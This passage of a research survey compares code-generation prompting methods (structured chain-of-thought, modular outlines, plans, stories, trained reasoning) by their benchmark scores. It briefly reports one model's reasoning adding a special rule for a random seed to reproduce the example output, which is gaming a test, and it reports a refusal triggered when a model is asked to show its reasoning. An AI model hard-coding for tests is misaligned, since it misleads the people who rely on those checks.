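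SCoT scored highest in all six columns, leading chain-of-thought by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 13.79% is the relative gain for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, where the absolute gain was 7.35 points. As with self-planning, the lead shrank when the model could make several attempts. At Pass@5 on the same problems, it was 1.8 points (77.32% versus 75.52%).

Changing the exemplars made little difference. With three sets of example tasks, GPT-3.5 scored between 59.36% and 60.64% with SCoT on HumanEval, and between 51.36% and 53.29% with chain-of-thought. Li and colleagues also had a doctoral student, a product manager and a developer each write the exemplar reasoning for the same tasks. SCoT stayed between 59.48% and 60.64%, and its lead over chain-of-thought was never below 7.3 points. The main result uses the best-scoring set and the best-scoring writer, which raises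 SCoT's score by only about a point and raises chain-of-thought's score too.

Ten developers then rated 200 GPT-3.5 programs from each method from 0 to 2, without knowing which method had produced them. SCoT averaged 1.41 for correctness, compared with 1.23 for chain-of-thought. It also scored higher for freedom from "code smells", or signs of poor design (1.87 to 1.69), and for maintainability (1.87 to 1.62). In one example, two programs that check whether a list only rises or only falls both pass the tests. The program written from exemplars alone packs the check into one dense statement, while the SCoT program uses two clearly named flags.

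### How much of the gain comes from the structure

SCoT and the chain-of-thought baseline differed in more than the template. SCoT used two calls, while the baseline wrote its reasoning and code in one. Li and colleagues scored 20 programs per problem. They sampled all output from the baselines at a temperature of 0.8, but for SCoT they sampled 20 templates at 0.8 and generated the code from each at temperature 0.

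Temperature could matter a lot. Li and colleagues measured 40.20% for direct generation by Codex on HumanEval, while Jiang and colleagues measured 48.1% with the same model. This 7.9-point gap is larger than SCoT's 6.0-point lead over chain-of-thought on Codex. Jiang and colleagues left out eight of the problems, but that could raise the score by only about two points. Much of the rest may come from sampling at a temperature of 0.8.

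Li and colleagues discuss the number of calls but not the temperature. They argue that using one call or two is equivalent in theory, because the model conditions each token on everything before it either way. That holds only if the prompts and settings are the same, and here they differed. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the number of calls made a large difference to zero-shot chain-of-thought.

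Their ablation is better evidence. An ablation removes one component of a method at a time to see how much the score falls. All three versions below used two calls to GPT-3.5.

| Version | HumanEval | MBPP | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoT | 60.64 | 46.98 | 57.06 |
| Without the input-output line | 59.65 | 46.13 | 56.61 |
| Without the three structures | 55.67 | 43.36 | 54.79 |
| Chain-of-thought in one call | 53.29 | 41.83 | 53.51 |

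Replacing the structured steps with plain ones lost 5.0 points on HumanEval, 3.6 on MBPP and 2.3 on the C++ tasks. That is about two-thirds of SCoT's lead over chain-of-thought on each benchmark. The remaining third could come from the input-output line, the second call, the temperature or the instruction to check for errors. The input-output line seems to contribute at most a point. (The paper's own summary credits the structures with a relative gain of up to 12.73% and the input-output line with 6.37%, but the scores in its table work out at no more than 8.9% and 1.8%.)

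Li and colleagues also tried pseudocode in place of SCoT. Of 100 SCoTs they reviewed, 26 were nearly pseudocode. The others were more abstract, with a step such as "calculate the sum of the list" where pseudocode would have a loop and an addition. The pseudocode version scored 55.23% on HumanEval, 43.28% on MBPP and 54.25% on the C++ tasks, within two points of chain-of-thought on each. Jiang and colleagues' line-by-line reasoning also scored below a short plan. Structure seems to help when it sets the order and nesting of the steps, but not when the model has to write most of the program to fill it in.

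### Later methods and what they fix

SCoT specifies how the reasoning steps connect. Among later methods, *MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2025) specifies the depth of the outline, and *Chain of Grounded Objectives* (Yeo, Hwang and Ma, 2025) specifies what kind of statement it contains. *CodePlan* (Wen, Guan et al., 2025) trains the model to plan in code. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) has a model rewrite the task and does not constrain the reasoning.

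| Method | Fixed in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| SCoT | Input-output line; sequence, branch and loop | Wording and detail of each step; whether the code follows the template |
| Modularization-of-thought | Up to three levels of sub-tasks, each with a purpose, a rationale and a strategy | Number of sub-tasks; which ones become separate functions |
| Chain of grounded objectives | Goals, written like code comments | Steps, order and control flow |
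| CodePlan | Plan in Python-style pseudocode, learned in training | Everything the plan contains |
| StoryCoder | A story with an overview, constraints and examples | Genre and plot; all reasoning about the code |

MSCoT applies SCoT's format to more programming languages. Pujar and colleagues describe it as a trained model that writes a structured chain-of-thought before the code, in 11 languages besides Python. How it compares with SCoT depends partly on which model writes the plan, which a later section covers.

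#### Modularization-of-thought

Pan and Zhang's MoT has the model break a task into high-level sub-tasks, then intermediate ones, then detailed operations. For each, the model notes its purpose, the reason for the chosen approach and how to carry it out. It can stop breaking down a sub-task once it is simple enough to code directly. The model then writes the program from the top of the hierarchy down, starting with function names and arguments.

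Their worked example is again the largest inner sum divided by K. The outline has 13 sub-tasks, and the finished program has five functions. One only performs the division, and another only calls Python's built-in `sum`. Pan and Zhang recognise the risk of splitting programs too finely, and their rules let the model fold simple sub-tasks into the surrounding code, but the rules did not prevent over-splitting here.

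With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, MoT scored 92.1% on HumanEval, compared with 88.4% for direct generation and 86.6% for SCoT. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MoT scored 95.1%, compared with 93.3% for direct generation and 84.8% for SCoT. MoT's HumanEval score with GPT-4o-mini was 83.5% with one level, 85.4% with two, 92.1% with three and 87.2% with four. Only the three-level version beat direct generation, and the same was true on HumanEval with added tests. Pan and Zhang compared the depths on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, which probably makes the three-level version look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

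MoT's ablation with DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence for how much each component adds. MoT's HumanEval score fell to 64.6% without the hierarchy and to 58.5% without the module-by-module approach, both about 30 points or more below the same model's score with no template. Such large losses on easy problems suggest that the cut-down prompts did active harm, perhaps by leading the model to write incomplete programs.

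Pan and Zhang also tested GPT-5 on NL2Repo-Bench, where the model has to write a whole software project from a description and the score is the average share of tests passed. MoT scored 29.7% overall, compared with 21.7% for direct generation. MoT was well ahead on the medium tasks (36.8% to 20.7%) and the hard ones (20.7% to 9.6%), but behind on the easy ones (34.8% to 38.4%), perhaps because they don't need a three-level outline.

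#### Goals without steps

Chain of grounded objectives (CGO) is the loosest of these forms. The first prompt is little more than "Write objectives for the problem", with no exemplars. The second gives the model the task and the objectives and asks for the code. For the running task, the objectives might be to generate Fibonacci numbers in order, identify the primes among them, and return the n-th. Yeo and colleagues expected a model to use such statements well because they resemble the comments that accompany code in its training data.

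They compared CGO with self-planning and with a three-stage method that writes requirements, then pseudocode, then code. On HumanEval, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B scored 76.9% with direct generation, 79.5% with self-planning, 79.9% with the three-stage method and 80.3% with CGO. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 54.4%, 60.1%, 52.4% and 62.4% respectively, so the three-stage method did worse than direct generation on that model.

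CGO's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. With the 70B model on HumanEval, it averaged 115 tokens, compared with 362 for the pseudocode method. Replacing the word "objectives" with "requirements" in the prompt changed the scores by about a point or less on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

#### Plans written as code

CodePlan teaches models to plan through training rather than prompting. Wen and colleagues took two million question-answer pairs from the web and had Llama 3 8B summarise the logic of each answer as Python-like pseudocode of under 200 words. They then trained three other models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write the pseudocode before the answer.

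One example question is how many digits it takes to number the pages of a 240-page book. An untrained model answered 3, the number of digits in 240. The CodePlan model first wrote a loop that counts the digits in every page number, then worked through the ranges in words, counting 9 digits for pages 1 to 9, 180 for pages 10 to 99 and 423 for pages 100 to 240, for a total of 612.

Across 13 benchmarks, CodePlan achieved an average relative gain of 25.1% over the same training without plans. On one set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's score rose from 54.1% to 59.5%. Benchmarks with low starting scores raise the average considerably, because a few points there make a large relative gain. The benchmarks cover mathematics, symbolic puzzles, following instructions, answering questions from several documents and acting in a simulated household, but none tests code generation.

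Wen and colleagues also measured why pseudocode might make a better plan than prose. Take the logarithm of the factorisation from the self-planning section, and the difficulty of a planned answer becomes a sum:

$$-\log P(Z \mid X) \;-\; \log P(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Here X is the question, Z the plan and Y the answer. The first term is high when the model finds the plan hard to predict, and the second is high when the answer is still hard to predict given the plan. Plans in natural language scored 0.351 and 0.337, a total of 0.688, which is almost the same as the 0.689 for an answer without a plan. These plans only moved the difficulty from the answer to the plan. Plans in pseudocode scored 0.237 and 0.347, so they helped with the answer about as much as the natural-language plans and were much easier for the model to predict.

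This probably does not carry over to writing programs. A pseudocode plan works as a more exact outline for an essay or a calculation, but for a program it is close to a first draft of the answer. That may be why Li and colleagues' pseudocode variant did so little for GPT-3.5.

#### Rewriting the task as a story

StoryCoder applies a template to the question. A model picks an algorithm from eight categories and a literary genre of its choice, then retells the problem as a three-part story covering the task overview, the constraints, and the sample inputs and outputs. A model then solves the problem from the story, sometimes with the original text attached. The most common genre was fantasy quest for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and "mathematical mystery" for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

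Jang and colleagues compared ten programs written from five stories with ten programs written by other methods. The table gives average Pass@10, in percent, for two groups of models. CodeForces is a set of 265 contest problems.

| Models and benchmark | Direct generation | Chain-of-thought | SCoT | StoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 closed models, HumanEval | 92.70 | 91.10 | 89.48 | 94.92 |
| 3 closed models, LiveCodeBench | 45.71 | 44.11 | 42.29 | 50.67 |
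| 3 closed models, CodeForces | 48.68 | 38.61 | 40.90 | 56.36 |
| 8 open models, HumanEval | 81.31 | 82.26 | 82.60 | 89.76 |
| 8 open models, LiveCodeBench | 26.36 | 27.57 | 26.93 | 32.22 |
| 8 open models, CodeForces | 18.96 | 19.32 | 19.26 | 28.58 |

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the stories' contribution. The open models worked from stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that had already chosen an algorithm for them. When open models wrote the stories, averages were 26–29% on LiveCodeBench and 22–24% on CodeForces. Jang and colleagues also generated stories at temperature 1.0 and code at 0.2. If the direct-generation baseline also used 0.2, its ten programs would have been much alike, while the five different stories added variety. PlanSearch and IdeaSearch also gained from variety, without using stories.

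The stories seemed to matter beyond that. Scores fell when the researchers forced the model to use unsuitable genres, such as legal or administrative writing. Scores also fell when they mixed parts of different stories about the same problem, but stayed above those for the original wording. Jang and colleagues limit their claims to contest-style problems with exact inputs and outputs, and have not tested the method on open-ended work.

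The table also shows that SCoT does poorly on newer models. It trailed direct generation on all three benchmarks for the closed models and barely beat it for the open ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, solved 47.17% of the CodeForces problems with direct generation, 24.15% with SCoT and 19.62% with chain-of-thought.

### Do structured templates beat plans?

Pujar and colleagues report in their survey that methods which use the properties of code, such as its syntax and the fact that it can run, tend to perform better. This does not establish that SCoT and its relatives outperform self-planning, because the claim also covers methods that run and repair their programs, whose results do not show whether templates help. The survey also gathers scores from separate papers, so a fairer test would compare SCoT-style methods with self-planning on the same model and problems.

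Pan and Zhang compared MoT with self-planning and SCoT as baselines. Each RAL-Bench task requires a complete working project, and the score is the average share of tests passed. The other rows give Pass@1 in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Direct generation | Self-planning | SCoT | MoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 88.4 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP | 59.9 | 52.1 | 63.9 | 73.9 |
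| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 21.9 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAL-Bench | 12.2 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HumanEval | 93.3 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MBPP | 69.4 | 68.4 | 57.9 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, LiveCodeBench | 64.8 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RAL-Bench | 16.2 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 46.2 |

SCoT beat self-planning in four of the eight rows and lost in the other four. On MBPP it was 11.8 points ahead with GPT-4o-mini and 10.5 points behind with DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between a plan and a template. MoT scored highest in all eight rows, which supports using structured prompts, but Pan and Zhang developed MoT themselves and may not have gotten the best results from the baselines. Self-planning used an average of 522 input tokens per HumanEval problem in their tests, about as many as Jiang and colleagues' version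 with one exemplar instead of eight. Different models count tokens differently, but Pan and Zhang probably gave self-planning far fewer exemplars than it was designed for.

In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, the effect of their pseudocode method seemed to depend on model size. With the 8B Llama models, it scored below self-planning on all five benchmarks, by as much as 19.5 points. With the 70B models and GPT-3.5, it scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, by at most 4.1 points. Small models apparently lose more from errors in a long, exact outline than they gain from its precision.

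CGO beat self-planning in 14 of 15 comparisons in the same paper, by 0.2 to 5.6 points. This supports the survey's claim if CGO counts as a structure-based method, which is how Pujar and colleagues classify it. But its prompt has no loops, branches or input-output line, and its plain-language list of goals looks more like a short plan than like SCoT. If CGO counts as a plan, its results are evidence against the claim, because it also beat the pseudocode method in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

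## Letting the model reason freely

Papers use "free-form reasoning", or "chain-of-thought", for three different methods, and results for one of them often don't carry over to another.

| Method | What the prompt adds to the task | What shapes the reasoning | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | A phrase such as "Let's think step by step" | The model's general training | Tens to hundreds of tokens |
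| Chain-of-thought exemplars | A few solved tasks with written-out reasoning | Imitation of the exemplars | About a hundred tokens |
| Trained reasoning | Nothing | Reinforcement learning | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens |

Exemplars leave the model the least freedom, because it tends to copy their form. Jiang and colleagues report that a plan beat chain-of-thought, and Li and colleagues compare SCoT with chain-of-thought, but in both studies the prompts demonstrated each format. Neither study covers the long reasoning of current models.

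### What a short phrase changes

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, put a comment reading "Think step by step" before each HumanEval problem. They used small coding models that had not been trained to reason at length. Some were base models, which only continue text, and others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. The table gives Pass@1 in percent.

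| Model | Direct generation | With the phrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
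| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |

Much of this seems to have little to do with reasoning. With the phrase, the smallest Qwen base model wrote an average of 253 tokens instead of 317, so extra written reasoning can't explain its gain. It also hit the experiment's 512-token limit less often (38% instead of 48%). Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a base model treats the phrase as documentation, which often precedes code in its training data. But the phrase lowered the score of another base model, CodeLlama 7B, by 6.7 points.

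The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model instead wrote more with the phrase, 339 tokens compared with 227. The share of its outputs that hit the limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and none of those passed. But the phrase also lowered its score on outputs that fit within the limit, from 66.7% to 52.3%, so truncation explains only part of the drop. The changes were not statistically significant for the two larger instruction-tuned Qwen models, which are closer to what developers use.

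### How developers train a model to reason

Trained reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write. The method needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with tests. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from an ordinary language model in four stages, which included a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

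In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning. For code, a simple reward r is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer i then gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two that passed score +1.73 and the six that failed score −0.58. Training then makes the high-scoring answers, including their reasoning, more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

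In this basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer. Habits such as checking work or abandoning a bad idea become more common if they lead to passing programs more often, even though nobody specifies them. The reward also does not discourage long reasoning. Because the method relies on tests, it suits standardised tasks better than open-ended ones.

A smaller model can learn the same behavior by training on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was distilled from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

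### Using a reasoning model

OpenAI says in its documentation that its reasoning models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can't read these tokens but pay for them as output. They control how many the model uses through an effort setting, which ranges from "none" to "max" on models that support every level. Within each level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks.

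OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A model that reaches its limit while still reasoning can return no visible answer, so a benchmark with a tight limit can make a reasoning model look much worse than it is.

On some leading models, developers can no longer turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none" as a reasoning setting. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* guide for its Claude models, reasoning is always available to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, although they may skip it on easy requests. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning. Comparing a plan with "direct generation" on such a model therefore often means comparing reasoning with a requested plan to reasoning without one.

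### A trace for the running task

A trace is the text that a model writes while reasoning. For the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number, a short one could read:

The function returns the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. n = 1 gives 2 and n = 5 gives 89.

One option is to go through the primes and check whether each is a Fibonacci number. But the tenth answer is 433494437, so that would mean checking hundreds of millions of numbers, which is too slow.

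Go through the Fibonacci numbers instead and test each for primality.
Count the primes and stop at the n-th.

For the primality test, try every divisor in range(2, int(m ** 0.5)).

For n = 4, the function should return 13. 2, 3 and 5 are prime. For 8, `int(8 ** 0.5)` is 2 and `range(2, 2)` is empty, so 8 also counts as prime, and the function would return 8 instead of 13.

The range has to end at int(m ** 0.5) + 1. Now 2 divides 8, so the function skips 8 and returns 13. The function also has to exclude 1.

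n = 6: after 89 comes 144, which is even, then 233. Good.
```

Self-planning would have committed the model to the approach in its plan. Here the model reached its program by rejecting one approach, choosing another and correcting a bug. That may be why PlanSearch, which supplies a variety of ideas from outside the model's reasoning, added almost nothing for the reasoning model o1-mini.

The checks a model makes in its reasoning trace are less reliable than running the code. Without a tool for running programs, the model has to work out what the code would do, and it can get that wrong too.

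### What people found in written-out reasoning

Xue and colleagues studied six reasoning models on 100 BigCodeBench tasks, 14 of which the benchmark classes as hard. Raw traces are long and some models don't separate them from the answer, so the researchers told every model to write its reasoning in labelled steps. The models wrote 6.3 steps per task on average, usually a few dozen words each. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1's raw output on contest problems runs to about 15,000 tokens. The study therefore examines a tidied account of the reasoning, which may leave out much of what the model tried.

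On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.10 when it failed, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ did better with fewer steps. These patterns rest on very little data, since Gemini solved four of the 14 hard tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved two. On the other 86 tasks, the number of steps had almost no relation to success.

The researchers then asked the models to retry failed tasks with 10% to 100% more steps. This fixed some of the failures, but with no steady trend as the number of steps increased. In one case, going from six steps to nine fixed a program that cleans a data file, because the extra steps handled a missing file, an empty file and non-numeric columns. Some of the recoveries probably came from trying again. Separately, Xue and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could correct earlier failures without guidance.

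They also asked for fewer steps on tasks the models had solved. Cuts of 10% to 30% often did no harm on the ordinary tasks, but on the hard ones most models started failing after a 10% cut. Since 10% of six steps is less than one step, those failures may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. Larger cuts had a clearer effect. When one model went from seven steps to four, its reasoning left out reading the input file and writing the output file, and the program failed. Each reasoning step seems to work much like an item in a plan.

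For the last part of the study, 21 graduate students judged the reasoning. They marked whether each step was necessary, whether it followed from the steps before it, and whether the reasoning covered every requirement. Their ratings agreed closely. (The reported numbers don't quite fit together, as 21 people with ten tasks each could not have judged 100 tasks three times.)

The most common fault was incompleteness, found in 44.5% of the 600 accounts. In 32.2%, the model had not considered edge cases such as empty inputs or missing files. Contradictions and gaps in logic were rarer, but some were serious. On one task, the reasoning included a special rule for a particular random seed, apparently to reproduce the example output. On another, the model kept switching between ways of counting brackets before settling on one.

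The completeness of the reasoning was only weakly related to whether the program passed. The correlation between incomplete reasoning and failure was about 0.22 on the hard tasks and 0.10 on the others. A model can handle an edge case in its code without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the tests may not check for that case.

### What 3,376 raw traces contain

*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses raw traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and its distilled 8-billion-parameter version. The traces cover writing code, predicting a program's output, fixing bugs, and translating between programming languages. The 882 traces for writing code came from 442 LiveCodeBench problems.

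Two other language models divided each trace into passages and gave each passage one of eight labels, including understanding the problem, designing a solution, planning the implementation, writing code, verifying, recalling knowledge, and reflecting on the reasoning itself. People who relabelled a sample agreed well with the models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In code generation, 91.4% of the larger model's traces and 88.0% of the smaller one's went from understanding to design to implementation planning to verification, possibly with other passages in between. In the other three kinds of task, only 17.0% and 22.0% did. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the larger model wrote about three to nine times as many tokens when generating code as it did in the other tasks, and a longer trace has more chances to contain any given sequence.

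Planning and checking often alternated, as in the running example, so the steps did not strictly follow this sequence. The larger model typically went from understanding to design, checked the design, returned to it, planned the implementation and checked again.

Yin and colleagues also had three language models judge whether each trace was valid, meaning consistent and making progress towards a solution, and people decided the uncertain cases. For code generation, the larger model's invalid traces averaged 17,163 tokens, compared with 7,102 for its valid ones. The smaller model's valid traces often went from checking to planning and back to checking (46.6%, against 19.6% of invalid ones), while its invalid traces often alternated between redesigning and recalling knowledge (56.4%, against 15.9% of valid ones). Part of this difference follows from the definition, since judges looking for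 progress will mark down a trace that repeats steps without advancing.

Stopping the circling is a better test of whether it is useless. The researchers wrote a simple monitor that ended the reasoning when it detected such patterns, then had the model answer from what it had written so far. On code generation, this reduced token use by 35% to 53% across three models but lowered Pass@1 by 2.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Evidently, some traces that looked stuck would have reached a correct program.

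### A plan that nobody asked for

If about nine in ten traces already contain a design and an implementation plan, asking a reasoning model for a plan mostly gives the developer a say in the plan's form and its place in the process, rather than adding planning. Comparing structured planning with free-form reasoning is therefore partly a matter of comparing plans imposed by the developer with plans the model makes on its own.

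There can still be good reasons to ask for a written plan, since a person can't correct hidden reasoning or pass it to a different model. But a two-call method such as self-planning may lose information with a reasoning model, because the second call may receive only the plan, without the alternatives the model considered before writing it or its reasons for rejecting them.

Whether a later call can use the model's earlier reasoning depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 do not use reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, but GPT-5.6 models do if the developer links the calls. Two experiments with identical prompts could therefore give the second call different information.

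When a model's built-in reasoning is off, the developer has to prompt it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a mode without reasoning tokens, and The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* quotes a sample prompt for that mode that includes the line "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". Anthropic also recommends prompting for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback when built-in reasoning is off.

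### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Both companies generally advise against prescribing the steps of a reasoning model's work. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which dates from the time of o3 and o4-mini and is now part of its legacy documentation, says that telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI also recommends trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few that closely match the instructions if the output needs them.

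OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* extends the advice to whole procedures. It tells developers to describe the result they want, the constraints and the criteria for success, and to "avoid step-by-step process guidance unless the exact path matters". OpenAI explains that older prompts spelled out the process because older models needed the help. With a newer model, the same instructions can add noise, limit the solutions it considers or make its answers mechanical. The company also warns that higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking when instructions conflict or the task has no clear stopping point.

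OpenAI's two newest guides neither repeat nor withdraw this advice. The sample prompts in *Using GPT-6.2* set out the desired outcome, the project's coding conventions and the checks to run. *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends reviewing old instruction files, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to them than earlier models were. A planning template left over from an older project could therefore have more influence than its author expects.

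Anthropic's general guide similarly recommends general instructions over prescriptive steps, on the grounds that "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a handwritten plan. It still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. Examples remain useful when reasoning is on, because the model applies the method they show in its own reasoning.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. It also warns that telling the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal, after which some set-ups pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An experimenter testing chain-of-thought prompts on Fable 5 would therefore need to check which model wrote each program.

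### Tests of the advice

None of these guides supports with measurements the claim that prescribed steps make results worse. In one of the few relevant tests, Yin and colleagues added guidance based on their patterns to the prompt, encouraging the model to return to checking after planning and discouraging loops between redesign and recall. The table gives Pass@1 in percent on the LiveCodeBench problems, averaged over three runs, and output tokens per problem in thousands.

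| Model | Pass@1, ordinary prompt | Pass@1, with guidance | Tokens, ordinary prompt | Tokens, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.46 | 74.49 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.21 | 56.88 | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.78 | 87.80 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.29 | 91.17 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

The guidance helped all four models, though three gained about two points or less. The smallest gain, 0.67 points, is about three problems out of 442. Encouragement or discouragement alone lowered some scores, and only the combination improved all of them. The patterns came from traces on the same benchmark, which may have raised the scores slightly.

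This doesn't contradict the companies' advice, because the guidance concerned habits such as checking and left the choice of algorithm to the model. But it does suggest that some instructions about process can help a reasoning model. Pan and Zhang came closer to testing prescribed steps when they used self-planning and SCoT with DeepSeek-R1. These methods scored lower than direct generation on HumanEval but much higher on RAL-Bench. Neither study included models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the advice about GPT and Claude models remains largely untested in public.

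### Does a model need to reason before coding?

In principle, code can serve as part of the model's reasoning, because a helper function or a well-named variable can guide the rest of the program much as a plan step would. But in direct generation the model can't revise a line it has already written, which is a serious limitation mainly when the obvious approach fails.

The evidence broadly fits this. Models as strong as GPT-5 do so well on HumanEval with direct generation that reasoning first can add almost nothing. On harder contest problems, cutting the reasoning short lowered the accuracy of every model that Yin and colleagues tried. OpenAI recommends its "none" reasoning setting only for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning brings no benefit. It suggests "low" for straightforward coding and "medium" or "high" for longer coding work.

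The order of reasoning and code may also matter during training. Renbiao Liu and others asked in a 2025 paper whether language models need to learn reasoning before coding. Yin and colleagues summarise the answer as "not uniformly beneficial" and say the effect depends on how the reasoning is arranged relative to the code. Models that can think between tool calls already mix reasoning and coding, since they can write a program, run it and then reason about the result.

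## Comparing accuracy and cost on the same problems

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. In December 2025, Jin and colleagues published a comparison of five methods they had not invented: direct generation, zero-shot chain-of-thought, self-planning, SCoT and long free-form reasoning. They ran all five on six models, six sets of Python problems and twelve programming languages, probably the broadest comparison of these methods so far. The paper's text and tables disagree in several places, so the averages below come from the individual scores in the tables.

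### Most of the reasoning came from other models

The study's main limitation is that the coding models worked from text written by GPT-5-Mini, which was given three exemplars, or by DeepSeek-R1. The only reasoning they generated themselves was the "step by step" reasoning.

A difference between two methods can come from the format of the reasoning or from the model that wrote it. Zero-shot chain-of-thought did worse than SCoT, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated its own reasoning in the first case and was given the work of a much stronger model in the second. GPT-5 got its help from the smaller GPT-5-Mini. The study has no condition in which a coder writes its own plan. It also gives no scores for GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1 working alone, so readers cannot check how far the coders were reproducing those models' answers.

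A later experiment suggests that they often were. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) took complete reasoning traces from four models and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write programs from them. They used HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, which pair each original problem with a harder one whose solution must call the first solution. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% without traces and 79.3% with traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, exactly QwQ's own score. On MBPP Pro, it solved 68.1% without traces and 66.0% with traces from a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 65.8% itself. In both cases, the traces moved Qwen3-32B's score to about that of the model that wrote them.

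GPT-3.5 solved 68.3% of HumanEval problems by direct generation and 95.7% when given DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same score GPT-5 got by direct generation. A long reasoning trace often contains the whole program, so GPT-3.5 may have done little more than copy it out.

Jin and colleagues' version of SCoT may also differ from the method that Li and colleagues designed. Jin and colleagues describe its template in two quite different ways, as sequence, branch and loop structures in one place and as problem analysis, algorithm design and implementation in another.

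### Average accuracy

The six Python benchmarks are BigCodeBench, HumanEval, MBPP, MHPP, OpenEval (178 problems that emphasise multi-step planning) and CodeHarmony (153 problems that language models made from open-source code). The table shows each coder's average Pass@1 over the six, in percent, with the weakest first.

| Coder | Direct generation | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Self-planning | SCoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
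|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.59 | 44.65 | 49.83 | 49.90 | 53.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.74 | 46.48 | 55.20 | 55.08 | 58.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.79 | 55.05 | 58.47 | 56.24 | 58.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.89 | 52.33 | 59.98 | 58.20 | 59.32 |
| GPT-5 | 59.84 | 59.14 | 61.08 | 60.05 | 61.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.02 | 54.27 | 61.63 | 60.07 | 59.92 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

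The published averages differ slightly but give the same order: 58.86 for the long reasoning, 57.60 for self-planning, 56.65 for SCoT, 54.10 for direct generation and 52.03 for zero-shot chain-of-thought. The order also stays the same when every problem counts equally, which gives the 500 MBPP problems more weight than the 148 from BigCodeBench. The scores are then 58.9, 57.3, 56.6, 54.2 and 52.6.

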